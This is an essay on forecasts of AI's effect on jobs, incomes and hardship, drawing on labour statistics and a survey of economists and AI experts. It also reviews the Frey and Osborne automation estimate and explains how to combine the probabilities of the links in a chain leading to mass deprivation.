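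The labour economist Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment (*Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger 2026). He expects a long series of disruptions in one occupation after another, some fast and painful, with most of the change happening within jobs. He also asks people who predict both rapid growth and mass unemployment to explain who or what the extra output would be for. The models in which machines need large amounts of land offer one possible answer, but Berger is right that most public warnings don't include one.

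Software is his best example. AI is probably better at programming than at any other well-paid work, yet software developers' share of American employment rose over the year to October 2026. Job postings for developers also grew faster than postings for other workers. But the youngest developers were doing worse than before, so the occupation seems to be adapting partly by taking on fewer newcomers.

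The next few years should show whether firms can keep hiring fewer junior developers. They will eventually need to replace their experienced developers, and fewer people will have had the training. If developers' jobs adapt to AI, firms should start competing for juniors again, unless AI can do the senior work by then.

Both sides can accept low unemployment in 2027, so another year of it would settle little. The table shows where they differ.

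| | If the effect is late | If jobs adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 | The gap widens and spreads to workers in their thirties | The gap stops growing, then narrows |
| Time out of work | Experienced office staff take much longer to find jobs | Searches lengthen mainly in recessions |
| Participation at ages 25 to 54 | Falls while the economy grows | Stays near its present level |
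| Labour share of income | Falls quickly, and typical pay falls too | Falls slowly, if at all, while pay rises |
| Hunger and poverty | Rise without a recession | Follow recessions and benefit cuts |

Hiring of young workers would probably fall first, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues now update their figures every month. The clearest sign of a delayed effect would be a gap among workers in their thirties, whose experience seems to have protected them so far. Next, people would probably spend longer out of work, and labour force participation would then fall as some of them gave up looking for work.

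Each series can mislead. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the long-term unemployed rose from 24.3 to 27.6 per cent of all unemployed Americans, but their number barely changed. The percentage rose because there were fewer other unemployed people. The participation rate is useful only for people of working age, since an ageing population lowers the overall rate. The labour share can fall while workers get richer, as Autor and Kausik showed, so it needs to be read alongside pay.

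Hardship would probably appear in the data last, because people first use up savings and benefits. It is the only measure in the table that tracks mass harm directly, and in the United States it is becoming harder to follow. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its yearly report on how many households struggle to afford food. The Census Bureau still measures poverty but usually publishes each year's figures the following September. If lost wages began to push families into poverty in January 2027, the official figures might not show it until September 2028.

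## Forecasts and how to combine them

Labour statistics describe the recent past, but the warnings concern 2030 and later, for which there are only forecasts. Forecasters have said a lot about what AI will be able to do, less about its effect on jobs, and very little about hunger, deaths or disorder.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts for the American economy from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. The survey took about eight hours to complete. It ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

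Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but the final sample included only 121. Two of the 69 economists came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the main results give extra weight to more experienced economists and to North Americans.

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay, so the scenarios fit the first link of the chain fairly well.

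| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of one-day jobs | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can beat AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Fast improvements to existing technology, with human help | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it at human speed in any American home | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
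| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Respondents then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn. The table gives median forecasts for 2050.

| | Latest figure in the survey | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
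| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the missing workers in the economists' rapid scenario to AI, and the rest mainly to ageing and other trends. The economists expect unemployment of 6 per cent in that scenario, while the AI experts expect 8 per cent.

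The typical household gets richer in every column, so these are not forecasts of mass harm. The survey counts benefits and pensions as household income, as well as pay, so the forecast covers the second and third links together. But the typical household would get only a small part of the growth. Under rapid progress, its income rises by about a quarter while the economy more than doubles. A median also doesn't show how the poorest tenth would fare, and they would be the first to go hungry.

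The economists were far less certain about the rapid scenario than the medians suggest. Each gave a labour force participation rate for 2050 that they saw only a 10 per cent chance of falling below. The median answer was 45.5 per cent, which would mean about 46 million fewer people in the labour force than at the 2025 rate. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts, the chance of participation below 45 per cent in this scenario was about 14 per cent. Multiplying this by the 14 per cent chance of rapid progress gives about a 2 per cent chance that both happen. The participation rate doesn't measure hardship, since people who had stopped working might be destitute or living comfortably on dividends.

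### No question about hunger or deaths

None of the questions covered hunger, deaths, violence or political power. The closest were about household income and life satisfaction. Economists expected life satisfaction to fall from 6.7 to 6.5 out of 10 under rapid progress.

Respondents could express a catastrophe in their forecasts only through extreme answers. The instructions suggested answers such as −100 per cent growth if human economic activity had ceased, or a life satisfaction of 0 if humans had gone extinct. Some respondents gave −100 per cent as their low estimate of growth. One economist put the risk of a catastrophic outcome by 2050 at 10 per cent or more, and a superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40 per cent if anyone develops AGI. Neither gave lost wages as the cause.

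Answers like these have little effect on a median. If five people put the chance of a disaster at 0, 0, 1, 5 and 40 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the average is about 9. The survey's medians are therefore a reasonable guide to what most economists expect, but a poor one to how many fear something much worse.

### Faster AI, or larger effects?

Tom Cunningham, who later helped organise the July letter, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how much they differ.

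Suppose two economists both expect labour force participation of 55 per cent after rapid progress and 59 per cent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent. Their overall forecasts are 58.6 and 57.8 per cent, less than a percentage point apart. Two other economists agree on the chance of rapid progress, but one expects participation of 60 per cent in either case and the other expects 52 per cent. Their forecasts differ by eight points, entirely because they disagree about the economy.

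The real forecasts look more like the second pair. In economists' forecasts of participation in 2050, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounted for 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

The contrast is probably too sharp. The calculation separates rapid progress from everything else, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress count as agreeing about AI. The scenarios also stop in 2030, which leaves economists to make their own assumptions about AI after that. One expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in all three scenarios, and anyone who doubted that would have been forecasting the effects of a different technology. The calculation treats such differences as disagreement about economics.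 The forecasts for 2030 are less affected and still support Karger and colleagues' conclusion. Disagreement about effects accounts for 11.6 per cent of the variance in participation forecasts, while disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 0.2 per cent.

Economists and the public differed more in their views on policy than in their forecasts. Among economists, 72 per cent supported retraining, 37 per cent a universal basic income and 14 per cent a government job guarantee. Among the public, 48 per cent supported a basic income and 57 per cent a job guarantee. Retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for, but the survey did not ask which policies people would want if progress were rapid.

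### What changed after February 2026

The survey closed before the year's largest advances in AI. By late 2026, agents could do a day's programming, which roughly met the slow scenario's standard for programming four years early. AI had also proved several long-standing conjectures in mathematics, which went beyond the slow scenario for research, where AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.

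Robots were further behind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which is less than the moderate scenario requires. AI in late 2026 therefore fits none of the three scenarios well, and the 39 per cent probability that economists gave to slow progress looks too high.

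The economists' forecasts would not necessarily change much if they expected faster AI progress. If they raised their estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 per cent and kept their other views, their forecast for participation in 2050 would fall only from about 58 to 57 per cent. Karger and colleagues also mention a separate panel that gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026 but made similar economic forecasts. Participation had already dropped to 61.9 per cent by October 2026, close to the 61 per cent that economists expected for 2030. A bigger concern, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past because the survey showed historical data beside the questions.

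Some forecasts of AI itself have changed considerably. In 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil defended a forecast that full automation of remote work alone would take roughly another 30 years. In November 2026 he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning an even chance of it happening by then. *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier median for American growth above 5 per cent a year as 2055 to 2060, compared with 2035 to 2040 for Barnett.

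Other forecasters still disagree widely. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will rapidly improve itself until it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 per cent. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks AI that could sustain itself without people will probably exist within 10 years, while Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

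All these forecasts are about the first link. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, AI could become able to do everything years before most people lose their wages.

Newer surveys of economists cover the second link, but only up to ten years ahead. In the May 2026 poll that Weldon describes, almost two thirds of economists were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years, and fewer than 10 per cent thought it would. More than half expected it to reduce the earning power of many highly skilled workers. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth told the Clark Center, which polls economists, that technology that displaces workers has tended to lower labour force participation rather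 than raise unemployment, so the unemployment question may miss much of the effect.

A mid-2026 survey by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, found that 52 per cent of economists expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, while 35 per cent expected a net gain. The economists also forecast that unemployment would rise from 4.2 to about 4.4 per cent by the end of 2026, but in November it was 4.0 per cent.

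### What happened to the 47 per cent

The most famous forecast of automation, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), classed 47 per cent of American jobs as high risk. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and marked each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then described each of 702 occupations by nine measures, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a statistical model to predict the marks from the measures.

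For each occupation outside the 70, the model estimated the probability that the group would have marked it 1. An occupation was at high risk if that probability was at least 70 per cent, as 80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015) explains. The nine measures did not include the price of the machines or how employers would respond, so the 47 per cent was an estimate of exposure.

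Frey and Osborne wrote in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two" but were "not necessarily destined to disappear". Many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses. *Oops* (2022), from the American think tank ITIF, described the study as estimating that 47 per cent of jobs would probably be eliminated over 20 years, and declared it wrong after nine years. The figure also influenced policy. According to the New Statesman, one of the main designers of Finland's basic income trial cited the study.

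*Behind the headline number* criticises the method, especially the subjective choice of which occupations counted as fully automatable. Later estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were much lower. Hyee reports that the OECD estimated that 10 per cent of American jobs were at high risk, and 14 per cent on average across the countries studied.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* looked at 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in all of them, by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk ones. So risk estimates can help predict which jobs will grow more slowly, even if total employment keeps rising. This supports Frey and Osborne only indirectly, because the OECD used its own measure of risk.

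Frey and Osborne were less successful in predicting which work would be hard to automate. They expected people to keep three kinds of work for a decade or two: handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that needs social skill. They were broadly right about handling objects. But they thought a dishwasher's job would be easier to automate than a public relations specialist's, and by 2026 AI was much better at writing press releases than robots were at clearing tables. Most people in creative and social jobs were still employed, so the prediction about those jobs had not failed outright, and the two-decade period ends in 2033.

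AI capabilities have often advanced faster than recent forecasts predicted, but mass unemployment has so far not arrived when predicted. A forecaster who was right about capabilities may therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting the effect on jobs. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a track record on questions about 2050.

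### Multiplying the links

For mass deprivation to happen, the first four links of the chain all have to hold. The fifth determines whether it lasts. The probability of all four is

P(1) × P(2 if 1) × P(3 if 1 and 2) × P(4 if 1, 2 and 3)

Each probability assumes that the earlier links have held. The two sets of numbers below are invented.

| Link, if the earlier ones hold | Doubtful forecaster | Worried forecaster |
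|---|---|---|
| AI does most work more cheaply | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Income from work collapses | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Other income does not fill the gap | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| People go without necessities, or order breaks down | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All four | 1.2% | 24% |

The two forecasters' combined estimates differ by a factor of 20, though neither gives an extreme answer to any single question. Existing forecasts help only with the first two rows, because none of the surveys above included the third or fourth. Barnett's guess of a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years covers both of the first two rows, and combining it with the doubtful forecaster's last two numbers gives about 2 per cent.

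The links depend on one another, and treating them as independent is a common mistake. Someone might put the chance that the American government will leave tens of millions of people without an income at 5 per cent, because in most futures wages hold up and the problem never arises. The third row should instead give the chance of this happening if wages and the tax revenue from them have already collapsed, which could be much higher. It could also be lower than people fear, since Klein expects a government to respond better to 80 million lost jobs than to 8 million.

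The same mistake can occur when someone combines several people's forecasts. Suppose the two forecasters above are equally likely to be right. The chance of mass deprivation is then the average of 1.2 and 24 per cent, which is 12.6 per cent. Averaging their answers row by row and then multiplying gives only 7.4 per cent. That figure is too low because a forecaster who is right about wages is probably also right about the government. It is safer to multiply each person's own numbers first and then combine the results.

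The opposite mistake is to become convinced of one link and forget that the others can fail. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the four links should be only 66 per cent sure of the outcome. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation suggests that the first link is at least as likely as not to hold by then, but the other three could still fail.

Sceptics can also misuse multiplication by splitting the chain into many steps. Ten steps, each given a generous-sounding probability of 0.7, produce an overall probability of less than 3 per cent. Steps that nearly always happen together should count as one.

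### Several paths and small probabilities

Mass harm could also come about in other ways, so rejecting one path to it removes only part of the risk. People could permanently lose political power without going hungry. A financial crisis could cause a disastrous slump long before AI did most of the work, and a poor country could lose its export income while rich ones prospered. Suppose these three paths have chances of 2, 1 and 3 per cent, again invented, and the main chain has 1.2 per cent. The chance that at least one happens is 7.2 per cent if no two can happen together, and about 7 per cent if they are independent. If the less likely ones happen only when the most likely one does, it is 3 per cent.

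Even a 1.2 per cent chance may justify preparing. If the harm were a million deaths, a precaution that halved the chance of it would save 6,000 lives on average. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so it would be worth spending up to about $60 billion on that precaution. A system for sending money to every household within weeks would probably cost far less, and would also be useful in an ordinary recession. A policy that held back economic growth for years could easily cost more, and would be justified only if the probability were higher or the harm larger.
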